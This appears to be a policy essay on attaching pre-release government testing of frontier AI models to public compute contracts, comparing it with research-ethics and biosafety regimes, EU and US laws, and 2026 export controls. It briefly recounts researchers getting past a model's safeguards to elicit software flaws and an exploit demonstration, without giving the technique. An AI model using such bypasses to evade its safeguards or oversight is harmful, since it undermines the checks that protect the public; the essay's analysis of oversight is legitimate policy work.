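Contracts look more favourable in studies of real business relationships than in laboratory experiments. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) surveyed managers about information services their companies bought from outside suppliers. More detailed contracts went together with closer, more trusting relationships, and managers were more satisfied where they had both. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* presents the result as a challenge to common assumptions in social science.

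Detailed contracts could plausibly build trust. Two companies that negotiate one have to discuss who will do what, which prevents some later quarrels. The contract also limits how badly either can be hurt, so both may be more willing to take the first risk. But the survey can't establish that contracts cause trust. Companies that already trust each other may be willing to spend longer on a contract, or companies with a lot at stake may put more effort into both the contract and the relationship.

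Lumineau (2017) suggests that the two bodies of research may be compatible, because each has looked at only part of a larger question. It helps to distinguish terms that control the other party from terms that coordinate the work. In the records of 102 disputes between companies, control terms were associated with less faith in the other side's good intentions and made the companies less likely to continue working together. Coordination terms increased the companies' confidence in each other's competence, and companies with such terms were more likely to continue working together.

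The draft clause contains both coordination and control terms. The notice period, the named engineer and the institute's deadlines are mostly coordination, while the holdback and the power to recover the value of used chips are control. A government worried about goodwill could therefore use coordination terms freely and reserve control terms for serious breaches. If it dropped the control terms altogether, it would be back to something close to a memorandum.

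*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studies a situation closer to voluntary testing. It examines which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police their own compliance between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records.

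Surveillance and threats thus had opposite effects, although both put pressure on a company. One explanation is that a threat replaces a company's own reasons for improving, as the crowding-out theory predicts. Another is that threats draw in companies that would not otherwise have promised to improve and may never have meant to do much. If so, the result would not show that threats reduced anyone's goodwill.

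This finding favours a testing clause that emphasises checking. The institute could compare every developer's released version with the one it tested, without announcing in advance how it would punish each mismatch. A holdback is harder to classify. It threatens a loss, but it may feel more like a price because the developer accepts it in exchange for chips and can decline the deal.

If the pattern also holds for AI developers, there is reason for some caution about promises made under pressure in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's agreements offer ways to check. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 of how test results inform decisions to release models, and OpenAI and METR have yet to agree the scope of their second assessment. If OpenAI lets both go ahead on generous terms once public attention has moved on, that would suggest its promises were more than a reaction to bad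 publicity.

### Whose goodwill is it?

The day-care study's subjects were parents, and the experiments' subjects were individuals playing for small sums. In a company, the feelings at stake are those of the employees who deal with testers, and a contract would affect them in different ways. An engineer who enjoyed helping the institute might resent being named in a contract as a resource. The contract might also make it easier for the same engineer to help, because a manager who wanted the engineer's time for other work could no longer object.

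Lawyers would probably become more cautious. Suppose an engineer mentions to a tester that the April update is far better at finding software flaws than the January version. This is a useful tip under a memorandum, but under the draft clause it may be an admission that the update was a new model the company should have submitted 20 business days before release. A sensible lawyer would tell the engineer to answer only the questions in the schedule. The state could reduce this problem by promising in the contract not to use volunteered information to prove a breach, provided the developer corrects the breach within, say, ten days.

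Staff can have reasons to keep quiet even without a testing clause. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. He argues that this could discourage others from talking to outside evaluators, whether or not the firings were justified. An engineer deciding how much to tell a visitor from Apollo is likely to think about the firings before the terms of a compute contract.

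Executives have commercial reasons to welcome testers, and many of these would still apply under a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots, and they would still do both if testing were compulsory. Companies might, however, lose the public credit they get for volunteering. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) points out that OpenAI was among the first companies to enter into voluntary agreements, and no company could boast in the same way about obeying a contract. But a company that wanted the credit would then have to do more than its contract required, so the clause might push some developers to offer more.

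The money at stake is also much larger than in any of the experiments. A parent might come late partly out of irritation at a fine of 10 shekels, but a company with a model that earns $300 million a week is unlikely to choose its release date out of resentment. The economic model is probably a better guide to such decisions than the psychology. Resentment is more likely to affect things that cost a company almost nothing, such as how quickly someone answers a tester's email.

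### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 one part of the US government treated Anthropic harshly while another part was testing its models. About two months before the testing agreements of May 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over its limits on military uses of its models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* says this effectively blacklisted the company. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company sued to overturn it. The case was still unresolved in early June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

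Anthropic could have retaliated by ending its voluntary cooperation with the American institute, but it apparently did not. In May, a government spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

This is some evidence that a developer's goodwill, or whatever else keeps it testing voluntarily, can survive serious government coercion. Anthropic seems to have kept its dealings with testers at the Commerce Department separate from its dispute with the Pentagon. A state that wanted to protect goodwill might create a similar separation by having one agency enforce the compute contract while the institute only tests. The institute could then no longer decide for itself whether a developer had breached the clause.

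But Anthropic may have stayed for reasons that had little to do with goodwill. Sources at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and Axios reported that they saw a need to do so to avoid "more draconian steps". Anthropic also stood to gain from better relations, since the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. A company in that position has good reason to keep letting the government test its models even if it feels mistreated.

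We also can't tell from the word "ongoing" how fully Anthropic cooperated. It could have kept its agreement while giving testers fewer days, a less useful version of its model or slower answers, and the public would have seen no difference. The statement came from a government spokesperson, who had little reason to mention a decline. The designation also punished the company over a separate matter, whereas a testing clause would make the cooperation itself part of a commercial deal, a change that the day-care study suggests can backfire.

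Better evidence would require records of the help that contracts leave out. An institute could count how many unfinished models each developer offers, how long its engineers take to reply, and how often it reports a problem without being asked. If a government later put a testing clause into some compute contracts and not others, the institute could compare developers with and without the clause, before and after it took effect. The institute would need to start keeping records before then, and the comparison would still be rough because there are perhaps a dozen leading developers.

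## Would a clause for some developers make testing look optional for the rest?

A testing clause could work well on every developer that signs it and still weaken testing among those that don't. Most leading developers buy or rent their own chips, so they might never sign one. They accept some testing now, partly because governments and the public expect it of them. A clause for other companies could strengthen or weaken that expectation.

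### Two ways to read the same clause

Suppose a government gives free chips to a start-up on condition that the institute tests the start-up's models. A larger developer, with its own data centres, has been sharing models with the institute under a memorandum. Its finance director asks why the company should let testing delay a release that will earn $3 million a week. Until now, the safety team could answer that responsible developers let the institute test their models. The finance director can now reply that the start-up accepts testing in return for free chips, which the larger developer has not received.

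When a document lists the cases in which a duty applies, lawyers often infer that it doesn't apply in others, which supports the finance director. A government that wanted to test every developer could have said so, and by putting the duty only into compute contracts, it seems to concede that developers without those contracts have no such duty.

The larger developer has the same legal position as before, but refusing testing is now easier to defend to its own staff, journalists and officials. This could matter a great deal, because a voluntary practice depends almost entirely on people's sense of what a decent company does.

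The opposite argument is that a written term tends to become the customary standard. Once a government has defined a proper test, others can borrow the definition. An insurer deciding whether to cover a developer could ask if the institute had each model for 20 business days. A bank buying access to a model could put the same question on its purchasing form. Without a public text, each would have to invent its own standard, and most wouldn't bother.

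Courts might also see testing as optional for developers without the clause. In negligence cases, American and English courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although they can demand more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. A developer therefore couldn't defend itself just by showing that its rivals also skipped testing. But the injured party would have to prove that a test would have revealed the flaw and that the developer would have fixed it, which is difficult when the test never happened.

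Whether the clause makes testing look optional for other developers probably depends on how many it covers. If it binds one in ten, the 20-day requirement looks like a condition of a subsidy, but if it binds six in ten, a company that refuses starts to look unusual. Three American regimes have bound organisations that take public money and left compliance voluntary for others, and they give some idea of what those others do.

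### The box on the research ethics form

The Common Rule is a set of US federal regulations that protect research participants. It requires most federally funded studies to go before an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that can approve, change or reject them. Each institution that does such research for the health department files a written assurance with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). For many years, the assurance form also let American institutions promise to apply the rules to all their research on people, whoever paid for it. People called this "checking the box", according to the preamble to the revised rule (Federal Register, 2017).

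The promise was voluntary, but it had legal consequences. NCURA Magazine (2024) explains that if an institution had checked the box, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could investigate even studies the government had not funded.

Many institutions withdrew. IRB Advisor's *Experts* (2013), a trade newsletter article, gives figures from OHRP and from AAHRPP, a private body that accredits research ethics programmes. The main rule is subpart A of the regulations, and subparts B to D add protections for groups such as prisoners and children. The "everything" figures for around 2012 are what remains after subtracting the other two.

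| | Extended everything | Extended the main rule only | Extended nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | More than 75% checked the box | No separate figure | Under 25% |
| About 2012, OHRP's figures | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| About 2012, organisations accredited by AAHRPP | 27% | 22% | 51% |

By OHRP's figures, 63% of institutions still extended the main rule to all their research, so most had not abandoned the promise. The accredited organisations had withdrawn further, even though they had volunteered to have their ethics programmes inspected, which suggests that carelessness was not the main reason.

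Most of the reasons concern paperwork. Researchers at the University of Southern California had been required to report it if someone got dry eyes from answering an online questionnaire. Stanford University stopped annual reviews of about 1,000 nonmedical studies so that it could concentrate on riskier ones. Pascoe, in *To Check or Not to Check (the Box)…That is the Question*, points to the growing number of low-risk projects that only use existing data. An official at Aurora Health Care in Milwaukee instead wanted to limit OHRP's jurisdiction to federally funded studies. Later, Advarra, a company that runs review boards, warned that it was unclear which requirements of the revised rule applied to research covered only because of the box.

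Withdrawal also spread by example, much as the finance director would expect. Susan Rose, who ran the office at Southern California, told IRB Advisor that unchecking "had never crossed my mind" until she heard about it at an AAHRPP meeting. Aurora's official made the case to her managers partly by telling them how many other institutions were doing the same. An institution that would have been embarrassed to withdraw alone had company by 2013, when a Flexibility Coalition that Southern California had started two years earlier had more than 50 members.

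### Did people in the studies lose protection?

They lost some procedures, but there is little sign they lost much protection. Southern California told its researchers that unfunded studies must have protection equivalent to that of federal studies, and excluded nine kinds of study from the lighter rules. Stanford made random checks, asking researchers for their last three signed consent forms. *Balancing act*, another trade article, reports that the University of Michigan tried lighter review on studies without federal money, and that an audit found researchers and the IRB had stayed within the limits. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Flexibility Policy*, updated in August 2026, allows flexible review only for studies with no more than minimal risk.

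Nearly all of this evidence comes from the institutions themselves, and it concerns whether staff followed the new rules. A better test would compare how often participants were harmed before and after an institution unchecked the box. But serious harm is rare in low-risk studies, so even a large university might need many years of data. Molly Klote, a former director of OHRP, supports lighter review but told Report on Research Compliance that it "cannot become a rubber stamp" (*In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*, 2026). She advised institutions to write a policy and train staff before they start.

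The government eventually took the same view as the institutions that left. In 2017 it announced that it would remove the box, and said it expected this to make oversight of low-risk research more flexible without reducing protection. OHRP updated the form in March 2026, and CITI Program, which trains researchers, lists the removal of the box among the main changes. Institutions can still apply the federal rules to all their research as internal policy, but OHRP will not oversee research covered only by that policy.

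The nine-year delay offers some support for the idea that written terms become a wider standard, because some states' rules had come to depend on a voluntary checkbox on a federal form. A member of the public warned OHRP that removing the box would affect which protections apply in some states, such as Virginia. OHRP replied in its *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* that it had waited partly so that institutions could talk to their state legislatures.

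This history is reassuring about developers that use public compute for some models and their own chips for others. A university that unchecked the box still needed an IRB for its federal studies, and the same committee could review the rest. In AAHRPP's 2022 survey of accredited academic organisations, the median share of research with government funding was 18%, while 58% was unfunded or paid for internally. A federal requirement that covers less than a fifth of the research can evidently help sustain a committee that reviews much more. A developer might also extend testing to its other models, as some federal contractors kept their hiring practices after their contracts ended.

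Outside pressure also helped. When a regulation doesn't bind an organisation, AAHRPP's *Use of the Evaluation Instrument for Accreditation* tells it to "provide equivalent protections, when applicable". It isn't clear who would put similar pressure on AI developers. An insurer could, but only if developers wanted its insurance more than they wanted to release early.

The comparison is much weaker for developers that take no public compute. They are more like people who do research outside universities. According to *Citizen Scientists as Human Subjects*, a study needs no IRB review if it takes place outside an academic institution, has no federal funding and doesn't involve a product regulated by the FDA or EPA. Some of these projects have gone ahead without any independent review. Most scientific journals ask authors to describe the ethical oversight or explain why none was needed, but this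 doesn't affect someone who doesn't want to publish.

Universities relaxed the rules mainly for surveys and studies of old medical records, and kept full review for dangerous studies. The AI clause, by contrast, would probably leave out the developers with the most capable models, where the risks are higher.

### Genetic engineering without NIH money

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the research in the United States on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. The NIH Guidelines set safety rules for this research. *IBC Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) explained that if one recombinant DNA project at an institution had NIH support, all such projects there had to comply. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) still says that compliance is mandatory for every institution with NIH funding for this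 kind of research.

Companies that take no NIH money can choose to follow the Guidelines, which include a separate section on voluntary compliance (Federal Register, 1994). NIH (1997) stated that many private organisations had "elected to follow" them. It gave no number, because it mentioned this only to explain why it couldn't list every programme affected. "Many" could mean most of the industry or a few dozen well-known firms. It could also include companies that followed the rules in their main laboratory but not in a smaller one. The Guidelines therefore show that companies will adopt a public standard without being paid to, but not how many do so or how faithfully.

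Some companies must comply because other authorities adopted the same text. According to the 2009 guide, local ordinances, state regulations and private funders may all require compliance. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work within its limits, whoever funded it. This is good evidence that other bodies can adopt an existing written standard, since a city council could hardly have written its own biosafety manual. But the companies in Cambridge complied because of a law, so the example is better evidence of what legislators would do with a standard than of what insurers or customers would do.

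A testing clause could copy the rule that one grant binds a whole institution, so that it would apply to all of a developer's models if the developer used any public chips. But fewer developers would then sign, and more would be outside the agreement and able to argue that testing was someone else's obligation.

### DNA suppliers that screen their orders

Companies that make DNA to order began screening for dangerous requests before any law required it. In 2009 several of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. Members compare the genes customers order with those of known pathogens and check who the customers are. The US government published voluntary guidance for the industry the following year.

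In April 2024 the White House science office issued its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which would require researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. Even a supplier that had never received a federal grant would have a reason to screen, because it would otherwise lose sales to universities. It would probably find it easier to screen every order than to run two systems, so customers without federal money would go through the same checks.

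A testing clause lacks this mechanism. If a start-up accepts testing in return for chips, a developer with its own data centres loses no customers by refusing. It might gain some customers by releasing its model a month sooner.

The condition took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. Suppliers could still follow their own protocol and the older voluntary guidance, but they could no longer be sure what the government would require. Nine days is too short to show whether the condition made screening look optional to anyone it didn't cover, but the episode shows that a government can make a working voluntary standard a condition of funding and then leave its status in doubt.

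### How large a fall would cancel the gain?

None of these regimes gives a figure for how much testing would fall among developers outside a clause. It is still possible to work out how large a fall would matter. Let c be the share of developers that the clause covers, Δ the rise in their testing rate in percentage points, and f the fall among everyone else. If every developer releases the same number of models, the overall testing rate changes by:

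cΔ − (1 − c)f

The clause leaves fewer models tested than before if f is greater than cΔ/(1 − c).

Suppose developers release 100 models a year, the institute tests 40% of them, and a clause covers ten. If the rate for those ten rises to 95%, the institute tests 9.5 of them on average instead of four, a gain of 5.5 tests. A fall in the rate for the other 90 from 40% to about 34% would cancel that gain, because the institute would test 30.5 of them instead of 36.

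| Share of developers covered | Testing rate among them | Fall among the rest that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Rises from 40% to 95% | 2.9 points |
| 10% | Rises from 40% to 95% | 6.1 points |
| 25% | Rises from 40% to 95% | 18.3 points |
| 42% | Rises from 40% to 95% | About 40 points, so all other testing would have to stop |
| 10% | Rises from 80% to 95% | 1.7 points |

Wide coverage makes a clause much safer. In this example, a clause with coverage above about 42% would increase the number of tests even if every other developer withdrew. In the last row, most developers already volunteer, so a clause could add few tests and lose many. Nobody outside knows the true testing rate, but all five major American laboratories had testing agreements by May 2026, so among the leading developers it may be closer to 80% than to 40%.

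### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission from this calculation is that some models are far more dangerous than others. If testing a model outside the clause is worth w times as much as testing one inside it, the break-even fall becomes cΔ/[(1 − c)w]. With 10% coverage and w equal to 5, the break-even fall shrinks from 6.1 points to 1.2, or about one of the 90 models outside the clause. Public supercomputers mostly serve newcomers whose models trail the leaders, so w seems likely to be well above 1 for a clause in their contracts. A clause in leases for very large data centres might cover the leading developers and push w below 1.

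The calculation also assumes that the institute can carry out every test a developer accepts. Suppose it has staff for only 40 tests a year. The clause entitles the covered developers to 9.5 of them, which leaves 30.5 for the other 90 models. The testing rate for those models falls by 6.1 points, the break-even figure, even though no developer has refused a test. If the uncovered models are the more dangerous ones, the public is worse off. A government that adopts a clause should therefore pay for the extra tests or let the institute waive its right to test minor models.

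A testing rate also doesn't measure the quality of the tests. It wouldn't change if developers the clause doesn't cover kept submitting models but gave testers less time, or if the clause gave testers more time with a start-up's model.

These effects would be hard to observe because the number of models is small. If developers outside the clause released 30 models a year, two extra refusals would lower their testing rate by 6.7 points, enough to cancel the gain in the main example. But if each model had an independent 40% chance of being tested, the yearly rate would typically differ from 40% by about nine points by chance. Officials would do better to ask developers why they refused. If a company says it stopped sharing models because it "takes no public compute", that is much stronger evidence than a drop in the testing rate.

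### Making the clause look less like a price

The simplest fix is to state at the start of the contract that the clause records an existing expectation. The statement could read: "Both parties expect every developer of frontier models to allow pre-deployment testing, whether or not it uses public compute. This contract adds remedies for failing to meet that expectation." The safety team at the larger developer could then quote the contract to the finance director.

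Such a sentence would not bind companies that hadn't signed, and it would persuade them only if it were true. The Seoul commitments give it some support, because their signatories affirmed external red-teaming as current best practice, but they did not affirm government testing before release. The government would also have to act consistently with the sentence. If the institute spent all its time on start-ups with public chips and stopped asking larger developers for their models, those developers would reasonably conclude that little was expected of them.

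A stronger remedy is a common testing agreement that any developer can sign. The institute would publish one text covering access, deadlines and confidentiality. Compute contracts would include this text and add penalties such as a holdback. Developers with their own chips could sign the agreement by itself. The finance director would then see that companies with no public compute had accepted the same testing terms.

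The research ethics box suggests how to keep such volunteers. Institutions that checked it exposed themselves to federal investigation of research the government hadn't funded, and got little in return. A volunteer under the common agreement should face a lighter consequence for a missed test, perhaps only that the institute publishes the fact. It should also get something useful, such as the institute's promise to start on time and to pay for damage its tests cause. A signatory could leave by giving 90 days' notice, which the institute would publish with the company's reasons.

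The order of events matters too. DNA suppliers had agreed on a screening protocol 15 years before the government attached money to screening, so nobody could say that screening was merely a condition of a grant. A government could likewise invite the leading developers to sign the common agreement before putting it into compute contracts. It should set a date for adding the clause whether or not they have all signed, perhaps six months after the invitation, because otherwise a developer that disliked the clause could block it by not signing.

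## How does a compute contract compare with statutes, procurement rules and export controls?

A legislature could require testing of every frontier developer, wherever it gets its chips, and nobody could say that developers were accepting testing in exchange for a subsidy. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to test their own models and to publish or report what they did. None requires developers to give each new model to a government institute before release. In the summer of 2026, the US government held back Anthropic and OpenAI models without any testing law, using export controls in one case and a request in the other.

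### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, including American companies. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries that risk. These developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

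The Act leaves routine testing to the developer. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds the outside evaluators and the guideline of 20 business days that the draft clause borrowed from. A signatory can hire a private firm as the evaluator, so no government has to see the model. The signatory must still give the Commission's AI Office a written report on the model, normally by the time of release.

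The Commission can also examine a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. This power is probably the closest thing in force to a government's right to test. But the Commission uses it case by case, and the Act doesn't guarantee it any time with each new model before release.

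The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer's only income is the $300 million a week from the earlier example, its maximum fine is $468 million, while a four-week delay costs $1.2 billion, so the fine alone might not persuade it to wait. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market, which would cost far more. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to any change to the Act, which often takes years, though officials can revise the Code sooner.

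### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns much of the Seoul commitments into law. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish how much outside evaluators took part in the assessment, though it could lawfully report that they took no part.

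The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A model that earns $3 million a week brings in that much in a little over two days.

SB 53 could still enforce an institute's test indirectly, because a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. If a developer promised in its framework to give the institute 20 days with every model, it could owe the penalty for skipping a test. However, the developer writes the framework and could later remove the promise, provided it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

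New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* lists Illinois's SB 315 beside these two laws as part of a harmonised approach among the states. A state can require a developer to offer its model to the American institute, but no state can make the institute test the model, because the institute is a federal body.

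Another California bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers for having their safety practices certified. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to do the certifying, and certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over harm their models caused. A compute contract is similar, but it offers chips instead of legal protection. A developer that didn't fear lawsuits could have declined certification, much as one with its own data centres can decline a testing clause.

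### OpenAI's proposal and the administration's objection

OpenAI has asked for a stricter rule than any of these. On 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity, it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposes making the American institute the government's main body for frontier safety. Trump's order had instead divided testing among several national security agencies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes.

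Under OpenAI's plan, developers of the most powerful models would have to let the institute test them before release. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the testing institute could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline. The draft clause has almost the same terms, but OpenAI's plan would also bind developers that take no public compute. The paper concludes that the plan's testing requirement would have real force only if the testers had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release, and the draft clause has the same weakness.

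The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had commercial reasons as well as safety concerns for requesting compulsory tests. Large companies can absorb the cost of these tests more easily than small ones, and the tests could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. OpenAI repeated its request in September, and The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that it included evaluation "gates" before deployment.

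The Trump administration objects that compulsory rules burden American companies. On its first day it cancelled a Biden-era requirement to submit safety tests, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* (thezvi) reports that Trump called off the signing of even the voluntary June order because he thought it too burdensome. He signed it after officials shortened the government's early access.

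Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, still thought the order was a mistake. He asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. He also objected to the classified threshold, because most of a developer's researchers lack security clearance and wouldn't know whether the rules covered their own model. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, noted that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. A testing clause can set a public threshold and deadlines for the state. Ball's question about the 30 days is harder to resolve, because testing under a clause would make a model safer only if the testers found flaws that the developer could repair in time.

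### The bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make government testing compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before release, and again after substantial changes, along with information about training and safety tests. The bill assigns the testing to the NSA even though the institute already tests models. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace a government review because they lack capacity and security clearances.

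The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on independent auditors. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, which would make it harder for the government to stop a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge that the model posed a near-term threat of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

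The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the institute into law but keep testing voluntary. Transformer reports that the bill would also order a study of whether the institute needs more authority. Some members wanted the institute's budget to be closer to the $100 million in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, but a House spending rule limited it to $20 million.

| Proposal | Who would examine models | Could the findings stop a release? |
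|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | The American institute, before release | No |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Generally, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations; not if the NSA misses its deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Independent auditors | Only through an emergency order from the commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only through a federal judge |
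| AI Security and Innovation Act | The American institute, if the developer agrees | No |
| Draft testing clause | The institute, for 20 business days | No |

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes anything that happens during structured testing from its definition of an incident. The breach at Hugging Face that prompted the bill began during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill therefore can't replace a contract term on who pays when a test goes wrong.

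Congress had passed none of these proposals by the beginning of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a testing law, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming that every member voted. Testing has supporters in both parties, so an override is possible, but a government that wants the tests in 2027 can't count on it.

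### Reporting orders and government purchases

A president can create some duties without a new law. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, gives the president emergency powers over industry. In January 2024 the Biden administration began using it to make developers of major AI systems share their safety test results with the Commerce Department. The companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). They ran the tests themselves, and the order did not give government testers access to any model. Anyone who wilfully withholds information required under the Act can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

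This duty applied to developers regardless of whose chips they used, and it lasted about a year. Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025 by revoking the order that imposed it. Cancelling a signed contract would have risked a claim for breach, although his officials could have stopped enforcing the testing clause.

The government can also attach conditions when it buys AI. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to include terms on political neutrality in their contracts for language models, and to charge suppliers that broke those terms the cost of removing their models. An agency could write a testing term with the same remedy. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would instead ban some purchases, including purchases of software that relies on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

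A purchasing condition could cover leading developers that own their chips but want government customers. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist cited by thezvi, expects that companies will have to join the voluntary June framework to get federal business. A purchasing condition would not cover a start-up with nothing to sell to the government, but a compute contract might.

Purchasing also avoids the timing problem in compute contracts, because a buyer pays for a model that already exists. The buyer can ask for proof that the institute had the model for 20 days before its public release, and buy elsewhere if the developer can't provide it.

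The strength of the sanction depends on the government's share of the developer's business. A developer that makes $30 million a year in profit from federal sales would probably let the institute test its model if a four-week delay cost $12 million, as in the smaller example. Losing that $30 million would hardly matter to a developer that loses $1.2 billion by waiting. An agency that badly wants the newest model may also waive the condition, much as a compute supplier might.

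### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the British institute and private testers had worked with it to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous cyber abilities.

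Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

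Anthropic disputed the danger. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders had little else to judge by because the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again on 26 June, and his department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the American institute tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls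 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Testing before release therefore did not protect Anthropic from the shutdown, though testing afterwards may have helped end it. A developer could have met every duty in the draft clause, received a good report from the institute, and still lost its customers on 12 June.

The government's legal power to do this is uncertain. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. But the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. An Anthropic customer with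 staff in Canada has sued.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case was milder because officials only asked. The company showed them GPT-5.6 before launch and, at their request, released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. TechSpot, citing The Information, traces the request to concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed because this seemed the best way to a wider release within weeks, and that the company did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

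A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the American institute did more testing during the delay and that OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced a public release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said that any testing was voluntary.

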